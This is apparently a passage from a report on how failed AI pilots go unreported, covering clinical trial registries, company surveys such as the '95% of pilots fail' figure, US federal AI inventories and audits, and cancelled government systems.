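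Differences in method raise the figure. He and colleagues set no time limit, so an article published six years after a trial ended still counted. They also searched for articles on all 3,710 registered studies but divided the 380 they found by the 1,106 completed studies. Some of those articles probably belong to studies that the registry still listed as ongoing, so the share of completed studies with an article is at most 34.4% and probably lower.

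The two teams also drew their samples differently. Maru included studies that used AI only as a research method, whereas He and colleagues required AI to be part of what was being tested. They also searched a different literature database, Dimensions.ai. It isn't clear how much each choice matters.

Late registration could inflate the disclosure rate further. He and colleagues counted 181 articles published within a year of the trial's start, which is very fast for a trial. They suspect that some teams registered late because a journal required a registration number. A team that registers only once it has a paper to submit is already likely to publish, so including its trial pushes the overall rate above the rate for teams that registered on time.

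He and colleagues also checked whether published articles included trial registration numbers. Of 28,248 publications on AI in clinical settings, 1,863 (6.6%) did. Many of the others were not trials and did not need registration. Still, most published work on clinical AI has no registry entry that an outsider could follow up, and the same is presumably true of most unpublished work.

### Outcomes missing from published trials

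He and colleagues compared the registry entry with the journal article for the 26 trials that had results in both. Two trials had two articles each, giving 28 pairs. None of the pairs agreed completely. In 15 of the 28 (53.6%), the article reported fewer secondary outcomes than the registry did. Secondary outcomes are the measures a trial collects in addition to its primary outcome, the one it was mainly designed to test.

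In 15 of the 28 pairs, the article listed fewer adverse events, which are medical problems that patients had during the trial, whether or not the AI caused them. In 21 pairs, missing data made it impossible to compare how often these events occurred. A hospital that relied on the article alone could underestimate the tool's risks.

The articles matched the registry more closely on primary outcomes. Only two reported fewer of them than the registry did, and two reported an effect in a different direction. Selective reporting therefore mostly affected the parts of a trial that get less attention.

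These 28 pairs come from the 2% of completed trials whose teams reported twice, and those teams may be more careful than most. Some omissions are innocent. Registries ask for every outcome in a fixed layout, while journals limit article length, and a team may have saved some outcomes for a second paper. He and colleagues counted any outcome that had not appeared by the time of their search as selectively reported.

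Outside AI, *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* reviewed 27 earlier studies and found that a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy between their registered and published primary outcomes. The study by He and colleagues instead compared posted results with articles, so we can't use the two figures to rank AI against other medicine, though they do suggest that the problem is old.

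Readers often lack the information they need to check published AI trials. Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, examined 65 published randomised trials of AI. Only 31% met the reporting standard on access to the full trial protocol, which shows what the team planned to measure. Only 20% stated which version of the algorithm was tested. If an algorithm from the other 80% later fails, readers can't tell whether it is the version that passed the trial.

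### Cleared devices and newer trials

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) began with products instead of trials in a follow-up, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. They tried to link every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025 to a registered trial, and could do so for 34 of the 1,357. Of those 34, 12 had results on the registry, 12 had a journal article, and three had been tested mainly on outcomes such as death, serious illness or the ability to live independently.

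The figure of 34 is probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials through links in the FDA's summary of each device, so they missed any trial that the summary did not link to. They found registered trials for only three of 1,059 radiology devices. About a third of the 34 had reported results on the registry and about a third in a journal, compared with 11% and 25% of the trials in Maru's study. The sample also contains only products that reached the market, so it leaves out any tool that a company dropped after a failed trial, along with the trial itself.

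The number of registered studies has grown quickly since Maru's cut-off. Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, used language models to sort ClinicalTrials.gov entries and identified 8,532 AI studies by the end of April 2026, 78% of which had started in 2020 or later. Maru's 316 studies therefore come from a small early group that finished before chatbots based on large language models came into wide use. Studies that ended in 2022 and most of 2023 have now passed the three-year mark, so a repeat of Maru's count could cover far more studies.

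Many registered studies are also closer to proofs of concept than to pilots in the sense used here. Rokach classified 38% as tests on past data and another 21% as silent evaluations, in which the software runs alongside real care but nobody acts on its output.

### The results that do appear

Published randomised trials of AI are mostly favourable. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) covers 86 trials published between 2018 and November 2023. The primary outcome was favourable in 70 of them (81%). In 65 of those, AI brought a significant improvement, and the other five were designed to show only that it was no worse than the alternative. Of the 16 negative trials, 15 found no significant improvement and one found that the AI did significantly worse than doctors.

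Half of the 16 negative trials reported a significant improvement in some secondary outcome. These improvements may be real, but a trial that measures many secondary outcomes is more likely to show one by chance. A significant secondary result also gives the team something positive to put in the abstract.

*The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* describes an earlier review of 39 trials, which found positive results in 76.9% of them. The two reviews used different definitions and probably share some trials, so the difference between their results is not evidence of a trend.

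A high success rate does not prove publication bias, because teams usually run a randomised trial only after a tool has done well in cheaper tests. The sample is also narrow. Of the 86 trials Han and colleagues reviewed, 37 were in gastroenterology, and four groups ran 24 of those. Most of the 37 tested whether software that marks suspicious spots on live video helps doctors find more of them, a task that suits AI well. Han and colleagues still consider publication bias likely and call it a substantial threat to any overall judgement of how well AI works in clinics. They cite a 2023 review that could readily find publications for only nine of 627 registered AI trials, although many of the trials were still running.

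Some null results are published. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics that randomly assigned health workers to work with or without help from a language model. Among 9,691 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those in the AI group and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not significant after adjustment. The team found no sign that the tool was unsafe and concluded that any benefit was probably modest. Another clinic would want a result like this before buying a similar tool. The trial was registered in the Pan-African Clinical Trials Registry, which neither Maru nor He and colleagues used as a source of trials.

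### Reading the silence

Of Maru's 316 studies, 251 had disclosed no results after three years. The AI follow-ups can't show whether failures are more common among these studies than among the published ones, because nobody had a second source of results like the FDA files that Turner and colleagues used.

It is also unclear from the counts why a team didn't report its results. Maru suggests that exploratory studies are harder to publish, which fits the data, since randomised trials and those with more than 1,000 participants were published in journals more often. Some studies may therefore have gone unpublished because their design was weak, whatever they found. Weak design doesn't explain as well why only 7% of the older studies had posted results in the registry, which accepts summary results without a journal's approval.

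Disclosure theory predicts that withholding results should hurt a sponsor when everyone can see that a trial took place. Anyone can look up these trials, yet about four in five studies disclosed no results within three years. One reason may be that hospitals and universities sponsored about 71% of the 842 studies, and few of them had a product whose price would fall if buyers grew suspicious. Another may be that few people check for missing results. He and colleagues found that 96% of systematic reviews of clinical AI searched only databases of publications, so they would have missed any trial that was registered but never reported.

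These counts may leave out the trials most like a failed pilot, because both teams calculated their disclosure rates from studies marked as completed. A hospital that registers a trial of an AI tool but abandons it after two months because the software doesn't work should mark the trial as terminated, so the trial would not be counted among those with unreported results. He and colleagues found 79 trials that were suspended or terminated.

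## Company surveys of abandoned AI projects

Companies rarely enter their AI pilots in a public register, so the main way to count abandoned pilots is to survey the people who ran them. In an anonymous or confidential survey, managers can admit failures that their company would never announce publicly. Their answers help estimate how many failed pilots go unreported, but they give little detail about the results, because a respondent who ticks "abandoned" does not attach the evaluation and may not say whether the tool was dangerous, useless or too expensive.

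### The report behind "95% of pilots fail"

The best-known figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from NANDA, an AI agent infrastructure project that started at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The report draws on interviews with people at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. The researchers did this work between January and June 2025 and removed all company names, citing corporate disclosure policies and confidentiality agreements.

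Their summary states the result both as a share of organisations (95% get "zero return") and as a share of pilots (only 5% are "extracting millions in value"). The only chart that contains the 5% figure shows how far organisations had got with two kinds of tool.

| Stage | General-purpose chatbots | Task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

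A task-specific tool is one that a company builds or buys for a particular job, such as reviewing contracts. Out of every 100 organisations, 40 never looked into such a tool, 40 looked but did not run a pilot, 15 ran a pilot without success, and 5 succeeded. The 95% that did not succeed includes 80 organisations that never ran a pilot. Of the 20 that ran one, 5 succeeded, a success rate of 25%. Wiblin (2026) made this calculation in a critique for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

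Challapally and colleagues themselves used the narrower denominator for chatbots. They divided successes by pilots and got a success rate of about 83% (the rounded figures in the chart give 80%). If they had used the same calculation as for task-specific tools, they would have reported a 60% failure rate for chatbots.

The corrected figure of 25% is not reliable either. It counts organisations, so a company with one success in ten pilots would count as a success. The interviewers asked executives how many pilots they had launched since January 2024 and how many were now deployed at scale, which could have produced a success rate for pilots. But the report doesn't give those totals, and it acknowledges a lack of "precise data on total initiative volumes".

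The sample is also very small. If the chart is based on the 52 interviews, as Wiblin thinks, about ten organisations had piloted a task-specific tool and two or three had succeeded. A standard 95% confidence interval for three successes out of ten runs from about 7% to 65%. Elsewhere in the report, tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time and tools built in-house about 33% of the time. Any mixture of those two groups would have an overall rate between 33% and 67%, which is higher than 25% and hard to reconcile with 5%.

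The report also defines success in two ways. In the text under the chart, a tool succeeds if users or executives say it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, success means deployment beyond the pilot phase with measurable performance indicators, and the team measured financial returns six months after the pilot. A tool that staff used every day to save a little time could meet the second definition but not the first.

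Timing probably made the results look worse. Since the research ended in June 2025, only pilots finished by the end of 2024 could have had a full six-month check. Large companies typically took at least nine months to go from pilot to full implementation, so some of the apparent failures may have been unfinished projects. Wiblin adds that these pilots ran on models from 2024, which were much weaker than later ones.

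Another critique, *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*, notes that the interviewers asked about return on investment but the MIT report doesn't publish the answers. The critique also objects to the report's caveat that its figures are "directionally accurate", because the claim that 95% of organisations got nothing is specific.

Challapally and colleagues could also have tested for the file drawer problem directly, since they had both confidential interviews and publicly disclosed projects. A higher success rate among the public projects than among those described in confidence would have been evidence of publication bias, but they combined the two sources without comparing them.

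### How the wrong denominator spread

In *MIT report*, published in Fortune on August 18, 2025, Estrada wrote that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The headline matched a sentence in the MIT NANDA study's summary, so the press did not introduce the confusion between organisations and pilots. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) collected similar headlines from Forbes and Inc. and pointed out that the study never explained where the 95% came from.

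Later articles added errors. Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, put the sample at 150 interviews and 350 surveyed employees, but the report gives 52 and 153. Wiblin traces the larger numbers to Fortune's first article. He also found that when the story went viral, the link to the report led to a form for requesting a copy, so few people could check it. In November, a Fortune article (2025) stated that fewer than 20% of enterprise systems "made it beyond the pilot stage", but in the chart, 20% is the share of organisations that reached the pilot stage.

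### S&P Global's two figures

S&P Global (2025), which sells financial data and research, surveyed 1,006 mid-level and senior professionals in IT and other parts of the business across North America and Europe. The share of companies that abandoned most of their AI initiatives before production rose from 17% to 42% in a year. On average, organisations reported scrapping 46% of their projects between proof of concept and broad adoption.

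S&P's 42% is a share of companies, and its 46% is an average share of projects. Kahn's 2025 article incorrectly reports that companies had abandoned 42% of generative AI pilots. CIO Dive (2025) describes the 46% as proofs of concept that companies scrapped before production. S&P's wording is broader and covers projects scrapped before wide adoption, which could include a tool already in production in one department.

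The 46% is also an average across organisations, which can differ a lot from the share of all projects scrapped. Suppose one company runs two projects and scraps both, while another runs 98 and scraps 20. Their scrappage rates average about 60%, but only 22 of the 100 projects were scrapped.

Even so, the survey suggests that many abandoned projects go unreported. If each respondent worked for a different company, about 420 companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives. Chappidi and Singh list only 91 public cases, but these came from a repository of controversies, and companies may report elsewhere that they ended a project.

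Despite the abandoned projects, 76% of companies in the same survey reported that generative AI had a positive impact on revenue growth, and 74% reported one on cost management. A company that tries many ideas and drops most of them may be managing its pilots well. S&P blames the rise in failures partly on how quickly companies were adopting generative AI.

S&P also found that companies with higher failure rates were more concerned about reputational damage. That fits the idea that companies with the most failures have the strongest motive to keep quiet about them, although concern about reputation may also lead cautious companies to cancel more projects.

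### Where RAND's 80% comes from

Many articles credit RAND, a US research institute, with the finding that more than 80% of AI projects fail. RAND's researchers interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers about why projects fail, but did not measure the failure rate. They attributed the 80% figure to "some estimates".

Similar numbers had circulated for years. *A survey study of success factors in data science projects* (2022) opens with a claim from the technology news site VentureBeat that 87% of data science projects never reach production. It also cites a prediction by the advisory firm Gartner that 80% of analytics insights would fail to deliver business outcomes. The study surveyed 237 professionals about how they managed projects and did not produce either figure.

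In *Want your company's A.I. project to succeed?*, published in July, Kahn (2022) mentioned unnamed recent surveys in which business leaders put the failure rate of AI projects between 83% and 92%. The article profiled Arijit Sengupta, who sells AI software and promises that customers will see results within 30 days or pay nothing. In *Keep Your AI Projects on Track*, published in Harvard Business Review, Bojinov (2023) wrote that "some estimates" put the rate as high as 80%, almost double that of corporate IT projects a decade earlier.

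After RAND repeated the 80% figure, Tom's Hardware's *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail* presented it as RAND's own finding and changed the comparison from IT projects to technology startups. None of these articles gives a count of projects to support the figure.

RAND's interviews are more useful for understanding causes. According to *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* (2026), 84% of industry interviewees named leadership problems as the main cause of failure. But RAND interviewed engineers and data scientists, and their managers might have blamed the engineers instead.

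### Surveys from 2026

The consultancy Deloitte polled more than 3,000 executives for its 2026 report on AI in business. Fewer than a quarter said their companies had moved at least 40% of their pilots into production, according to The News International's *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (2026). The headline presents this share of companies as a share of pilots, much as the NANDA headlines did.

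Deloitte's result is compatible with a wide range of success rates. Suppose exactly a quarter of companies moved more than 40% of their pilots into production. If those companies only just passed 40% and the rest moved none, the average across all companies would be about 10%. If those companies moved every pilot and the rest fell just short of 40%, the average would be nearly 55%.

In *'Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data'*, Hale (2026) reported in November that more than half of firms had abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. Taken literally, that would include a firm that dropped one project out of fifty. S&P's earlier survey counted companies that dropped most of their projects, so comparing the two figures can't show whether abandonment has risen.

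### Why the figures cannot be averaged

The main figures measure different things.

| Source | Who took part | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challapally and colleagues | People at 52 organisations, 153 conference attendees | Organisations with no successful task-specific tool, including those that never ran a pilot | 95% |
| The same, as Wiblin recalculated it | The same | Organisations that piloted such a tool without success | 75% |
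| S&P Global | 1,006 professionals | Companies that abandoned most AI initiatives before production | 42% |
| S&P Global | The same | Average share of projects scrapped before broad adoption | 46% |
| Deloitte, as told by The News International | Over 3,000 executives | Companies that had moved less than 40% of pilots into production | Over 75% |
| RAND | 65 data scientists and engineers | Projects that "fail", from earlier estimates | Over 80% |

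A company can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose an insurer has piloted ten task-specific tools. It has scrapped four, is still testing three and has put three into production, one of which has clearly raised productivity. Its abandonment rate is 40%, but 70% of its pilots are not in production and 90% have shown no clear benefit so far. S&P would not count it among the companies that abandoned most of their projects. Deloitte would place it with the majority that had moved less than 40% of pilots into production. In NANDA's chart, it would be one of the 5% that succeeded.

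Companies may also report "no measurable profit" from a pilot because they didn't measure it. The News International cites a survey of 2,000 technology executives by IBM and Oxford Economics, in which 85% lacked real-time visibility into their AI spending. A company can't tell whether a pilot made money if it doesn't know what the pilot cost.

Reaching production also does not prove that a tool works. Some of Chappidi and Singh's respondents said that organisations had kept systems they should have dropped, and S&P and Deloitte would probably count those systems as successes.

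The definitions could also explain an apparent contradiction described in *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* (Romero, 2025). Ten weeks after the NANDA report went viral, a Wharton business school report found that 75% of enterprises already had a positive return on generative AI. Many companies could get a small return from chatbots while having no task-specific tool that markedly affects profit.

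### Who benefits from a high failure rate

None of the figures in the table comes from a national statistics office, and several of the organisations that publish or repeat them have something to sell. Consultancies such as Deloitte earn money by helping companies put AI into production, so they benefit from evidence that most companies struggle to do this, if consultants can fix the cause. The chipmaker AMD, which sells AI hardware, distributes a copy of S&P Global's report, though S&P's summary does not name an outside sponsor.

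The NANDA report has the clearest conflict of interest. It concludes that AI tools fail because they don't learn or remember, and recommends agent frameworks, including NANDA. According to Wiblin, all four authors were developing or selling such technology, and the report did not disclose this as a conflict of interest. Survey respondents rated unwillingness to adopt new tools as the most common barrier, ahead of the quality of the model's output. Kahn also noted NANDA's incentive in 2025 but saw no indication that the team had skewed its results.

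Commercial interests can bias which surveys companies publish, even if every respondent answers honestly. A firm that sells help with failing projects has little reason to publish a survey in which most projects went well, so surveys may have a file drawer problem too. Companies that sell AI models have the opposite incentive.

Forecasts have a similar problem and are easy to mistake for survey results. Gartner's widely available 30% figure, which APMdigest reported, was a prediction that companies would abandon at least that share of generative AI projects after proof of concept by the end of 2025.

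The choice of respondents also affects the results. Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that organisations willing to discuss their difficulties may differ from those that refuse. People who attend industry conferences may be keener on AI than their colleagues. Managers may also describe their own failed pilots as "still in progress", even when their answers are anonymous.

### Whether anyone outside heard

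The NANDA report includes its full interview guides, which have 17 questions for executives and 12 for managers and users. The questions cover budgets, suppliers, returns and staff cuts, but not whether the organisation told anyone outside about a failed pilot. S&P's published summary has no figure on disclosure either. The surveys suggest that failures are common, but they do not measure how many stay secret.

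Challapally and colleagues asked how leaders find AI products. Existing supplier relationships accounted for 20% of discoveries, new integrations and partner referrals for 15%, informal recommendations from peers for 13%, and industry publications or webinars for 6%. One head of procurement, who received numerous sales emails a day, found it hard to trust sellers and relied heavily on recommendations from peers. If warnings about bad products spread the same way, a company with few contacts will miss them.

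A few extra questions would let researchers measure disclosure directly. They could ask how many pilots a company had completed in a given period, how many had met their goals and how many had not, and how many in each group the company had described in a public document. The answers would give separate disclosure rates for successes and failures without requiring the company to identify any pilot. Some respondents wouldn't know what their communications or legal departments had released, so researchers would need to check a sample of the answers against public records.

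## Government records of retired and cancelled AI systems

Public bodies leave more records of discontinued AI systems than companies do. Most US federal agencies must publish a yearly list of their AI uses, including those they have stopped, so outsiders can find some of these systems without a survey or a leak. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent register built from the government's data file, breaks down the 2025 list as follows.

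| Stage | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | 1,479 | 41% |
| Deployed | 1,040 | 29% |
| Pilot | 440 | 12% |
| Retired | 314 | 9% |
| None of these (by subtraction) | 338 | 9% |
| Total | 3,611 | 100% |

### What agencies have to list

Under OMB's rules, an AI use counts as retired if the agency listed it in the previous year's inventory and has since stopped developing or using it. The agency must list it as retired once and may leave it out after that. Agencies can withhold an entry from the public on legal grounds, such as the exemptions in freedom of information law, but not to hide inefficiency or error, or "to prevent embarrassment". The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to take part, and most basic and applied research is exempt.

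The ban on hiding embarrassing information is unusually strict, but the inventory collects little information of that kind. Agencies describe the problem a tool should solve, its expected benefits, its outputs and the date it went live or its pilot began. The inventory has no field for why a use ended, when it ended or whether the benefits appeared. A reader may learn that an agency expected a tool to speed up benefit claims and has now retired it, but not whether the tool made dangerous errors, cost too much or was replaced by a better version.

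Agencies must answer OMB's questions about testing, impact assessment and monitoring only for fully deployed "high-impact" uses, so they can start and end a pilot without answering them. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Even for deployed uses of this kind, Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of entries lacked some required information.

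Agencies can also report 20 common uses collectively, including drafting documents, summarising reports and transcribing meetings. If one office drops its transcription tool because the tool invents quotations, the agency continues to certify that it uses AI for transcription.

### Pilots that fall between two inventories

Suppose an agency starts a pilot in February 2025 and abandons it in October. The pilot was not in the 2024 inventory, which agencies submitted in December 2024, so it does not meet OMB's definition of retired. The agency is no longer running the pilot when it submits its next inventory in December 2025, so the pilot never appears in an inventory.

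If the same pilot had succeeded and gone into full use in October, the agency would have listed it as deployed. The inventory's timing therefore biases it towards successes, even if every official reports honestly. The inventory is most likely to miss pilots that fail quickly, including any that an agency stopped within weeks because the tool was plainly unsafe.

### How many uses agencies retired

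FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reported that agencies had retired roughly 9% of the uses in the 2025 inventory (314 divided by 3,611). The 2024 total is the better denominator, because a retired use must come from the previous year's inventory and most of the 3,611 uses were new to the list. Sources give two figures for the 2024 total.

GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* puts the 2024 total of federal AI use cases at 1,757, while OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* gives 2,133. The lower figure probably comes from an early version of the inventory. When OMB first released it in December 2024, MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700* reported "over 1,700" uses. OMB then added late submissions, which brought the total to 2,133 by January 23, 2025. The choice of 2024 total also explains why GovExec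 reported a 105% rise in AI uses in 2025, while FedScoop reported a rise of nearly 70%.

| Denominator | Retired share |
|---|---|
| All 3,611 entries for 2025 | 8.7% |
| 2,133 entries for 2024 (later count) | 14.7% |
| 1,757 entries for 2024 (early count) | 17.9% |

The middle row gives the best estimate, that agencies retired about one in seven of the uses they had listed a year earlier. The true share would be higher if many of the 2024 entries were already marked as retired, because agencies could not retire those again, and lower if some of the uses later marked as retired had never been listed before. This is a retirement rate for all kinds of AI use, not a failure rate for pilots.

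Many other uses left the list without explanation. Brookings could match only a little over 1,000 uses by agency and name between the 2024 and 2025 inventories, leaving up to about 1,100 of the 2024 entries unmatched. Retirement alone cannot account for them, because a properly retired use would still appear in the 2025 file. Agencies probably renamed or merged some entries and moved others into the collective category. Another 137 belonged to the US Agency for International Development, which the government dismantled in 2025. OMB also allows agencies to remove uses that no longer meet its criteria.

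Some agencies may have deleted the entries for projects they had dropped. Each use is supposed to keep a permanent identification number, which would show whether this happened, but FedScoop and Brookings both found that some agencies do not maintain these numbers. Unmatched entries outnumber recorded retirements by more than three to one, so if even a small share of them were dropped projects, the true number of retirements would be noticeably higher than the recorded one.

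Comparisons between years also depend on what agencies decide to report. NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency had broadened its reporting without any major change in how it used AI.

### What auditors found behind the lists

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has checked several inventories against internal records. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' inventories. Some inventories left out required details, such as the life-cycle stage of an AI use, and two included tools that the agencies later decided were not AI.

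GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined the Internal Revenue Service's (IRS) internal AI inventory, which had 126 active uses in June 2025. The auditors found at least one quality problem in 62 entries. Nearly a tenth of the uses had no status or no life-cycle stage, so a reader could not tell whether they were running.

The IRS often listed its projects late. Eleven uses took one to two years or longer to reach its AI inventory, and a project that failed during that time might never have appeared there. The agency also removed entries over the years, some because they had never involved AI and others because the IRS had not finished the tool or put it into operation. The second group would include failed proofs of concept and pilots. In June 2025, the IRS labelled nine uses as permanently retired and 14 as paused. GAO thought both numbers might be too low because of staff cuts and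 other changes that year.

In 2024, the IRS's internal inventory, which auditors saw, listed 107 AI uses. Its public inventory listed 49, mainly because the rules let agencies leave out sensitive uses and some research.

The Small Business Administration published no AI inventory in 2024, though it had an internal list of 21 AI uses that year, according to GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*. By March 2025, it had decommissioned some, paused others and never deployed the rest. Its first public inventory, in March 2026, listed seven uses, all with start dates in 2025. It did not include the earlier 21, which fell outside OMB's definition of "retired" because they had never been on a public list.

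Officials could not explain why the agency had not published the 2024 list. Nobody had documented the decision, and the staff responsible had left. The agency had also failed to report a machine learning tool that it adopted in 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loans and later discontinued. Officials said they had looked for AI only within the office of the chief information officer. This looks more like a failure to publish than an effort to hide failures, but another agency planning a fraud detector would still have found nothing to learn from.

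### Lessons that nobody wrote down

An inventory can identify a failed project, but readers can learn what went wrong only if someone recorded it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the whole government. None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its AI purchases, even discontinued ones. Officials said their policies did not require it.

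One of the 13 was SoKat, a tool that scanned veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts so that crisis staff could respond. Veterans Affairs retired it in January 2023, before it reached production, after concluding that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify its extra cost. Staff did not document any lessons, which GAO called a missed opportunity for the department's several other AI projects for suicide prevention.

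In a second case, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used AI to assess storm and flood damage from aerial images. Officials found that the model did not reliably distinguish between types of dwelling, and they expected more errors in regions that did not resemble its training images. They told the supplier but did not document the problem. FEMA then kept the supplier for another year, and staff elsewhere in the country who used the same contract had no record of it. The agency had retired the tool by February 2026.

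Auditors chose the 13 purchases for variety, so the sample cannot show how often this happens across government. All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to start collecting lessons, and Homeland Security planned to change its guidance by July 2026.

A shared collection could still have the file drawer problem. OMB wants agencies to exchange "tools and best practices" through an online repository. Brookings proposes that agencies document both successes and lessons learned, but also suggests a public website to showcase new applications and counter the idea that government is no place for innovation. Given that purpose, the site's editors would have little reason to feature SoKat.

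### Sixty-one cancelled systems

When the Data Justice Lab, a research group, began looking for abandoned government systems in 2020, most countries had no inventory to search. Its report, *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), covered Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States. The team asked researchers and civil society groups for examples, then searched news reports, official documents and organisations' websites by keyword. They found 61 automated decision systems, meaning software that helps or replaces a human decision-maker, that governments had paused, cancelled or banned.

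| When it was stopped | Systems |
|---|---|
| During development | 3 |
| After a pilot or test | 9 |
| After full implementation or use | 31 |
| Banned in advance | 18 |

Many of the advance bans concerned facial recognition. Redden and colleagues caution that some police forces covered by these bans may already have tried the technology through outside companies such as Clearview AI. A few of the 18 could therefore involve unreported pilots.

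The team also recorded what had contributed to each decision, often finding several factors. The most common was doubt within government about whether the system was effective, in 31 of the 61 cases. (This is a different group from the 31 systems stopped after full use, though the two overlap.) Criticism or protest by civil society contributed in 26 cases, critical media coverage in 24, legal action in 19, and government concerns about privacy, fairness or discrimination in 13.

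By contrast, ethical concerns dominated in Chappidi and Singh's public cases. Those cases came from a repository of controversies, whereas Redden and colleagues also asked experts and read government documents. The two teams also sorted reasons differently, so neither set of figures gives a reliable breakdown of why governments abandon AI.

### Why failed pilots are probably under-counted

Excluding bans, governments stopped 43 systems, of which 9 (21%) ended after a pilot and 31 (72%) after full use. If pilots filter out bad systems, one would expect more to end after a pilot than after full use. For example, if governments ran 100 pilots, dropped 50, deployed the other 50 and later withdrew 10 of those, failed pilots would outnumber withdrawn systems by five to one. In that case, researchers would have to be about 17 times as likely to hear of a withdrawn system as of a failed pilot to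 end up with 9 failed pilots and 31 withdrawn systems.

Those numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. But even if governments dropped the same number of systems at each of the two stages, the researchers would still have to be more than three times as likely to hear about a withdrawn system.

How the 31 systems ended suggests why. Critical media coverage played a part in 17 cancellations, and 18 resulted from a government review or a legal challenge. A system in full use affects many people, some of whom complain, sue or talk to journalists. But officials can end a three-month pilot in a meeting, and the people whose data it processed may never know it existed. Redden and colleagues found that in many cases journalists first brought a trial or a working system to wide attention. They also had trouble finding people willing to be interviewed about some of the cancelled systems.

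Redden and colleagues emphasise another explanation, that governments may have put systems into use without adequate testing, leaving fewer pilots to fail. Both explanations could be true, and the data cannot separate them. Most of Chappidi and Singh's public cases also involved deployed systems, but those cases, too, had attracted attention.

At least one government tested a system openly. The German state of Baden-Württemberg tried PRECOBS, software that predicts where crimes will occur, and invited independent researchers to evaluate it. Their review informed the state's decision not to adopt it.

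### Britain's transparency records

The UK has a public website for records of the algorithms that help public bodies make decisions. The Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the website held only 33 records as of that January, while about 60 of the 87 bodies in the earlier official survey were piloting or planning AI. The comparison is inexact because the website concerns decision-making, and a department might be piloting a tool that only drafts emails.

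The committee found no systematic way of gathering lessons from pilots and recommended that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set one up and share the lessons. It also gave the department six months to report on how well other departments were following the transparency standard. The government had already issued guidance on evaluating AI tools and promised to pilot an "AI Knowledge Hub" for good practice and learning. The Treasury set up its panel of outside experts nearly a year later, which suggests that the problem persisted.

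The existing arrangements can miss cancelled systems, as the prototypes shelved by the Department for Work and Pensions show. The department publicly praised Aigent and A-cubed but did not announce that it had dropped them. In theory, public knowledge of a trial puts pressure on its owner to disclose the result, because silence makes people suspicious and can lower the owner's share price. A ministry has no share price, so it does not face that financial pressure.

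Under the American rules, the department would have had to list both tools as retired if they had been in the previous year's inventory. Readers could then have learned that the tools had ended before any journalist asked, but they would not have learned what had gone wrong, which emerged only through freedom of information requests. Such requests can produce better explanations than an inventory, but only for projects that somebody already knows to ask about.

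### Two evaluations of the same assistant

Some British departments publish disappointing results. In 2025, two of them released evaluations of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office assistant that the Australian Treasury had also tried. The Government Digital Service ran a trial with about 20,000 civil servants, who reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade also found that staff saved time on some tasks, but it found no robust evidence that this had made them more productive.

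The two evaluations' findings are compatible, because staff may overestimate the time they save or spend it on work that does not increase their output. A department that read only the first evaluation might expect 20,000 users to free up the equivalent of more than 1,000 full-time jobs, since 26 minutes is about 6% of a working day. The second evaluation gives the department a reason to measure output before counting on those savings.

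The less flattering result is also the kind that disclosure theory predicts organisations will volunteer, because it was only mildly disappointing and concerned a widely used product. Reporting on Aigent, a tool for disability benefit decisions that its department had already praised, was riskier.

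## Named failures and how they became public

Named cases show how failed AI projects became public. Inventories and surveys rarely record this, though they give a rough idea of how many projects end badly. Auditors, a trade publication, a union and a team of hospital researchers each made public one of the cases described here. AI laboratories have also published some of their own failures.

All of these cases became public, so they cannot show how often failures do. If a bank without a union had made the same mistake as Commonwealth Bank of Australia, people outside the bank might never have heard about it.

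### Cancellations without a technical explanation

MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston worked with IBM on software called the Oncology Expert Advisor. It was meant to apply IBM's Watson system to the medical records of lung cancer and leukaemia patients so that doctors could offer advice on care and match patients with clinical trials, according to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017). The University of Texas, which the centre is part of, audited the project and found that the centre had spent $62.1 million on the system and skirted the university's procurement rules. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures* (2017) reported the findings in February 2017, when the project was already on hold indefinitely.

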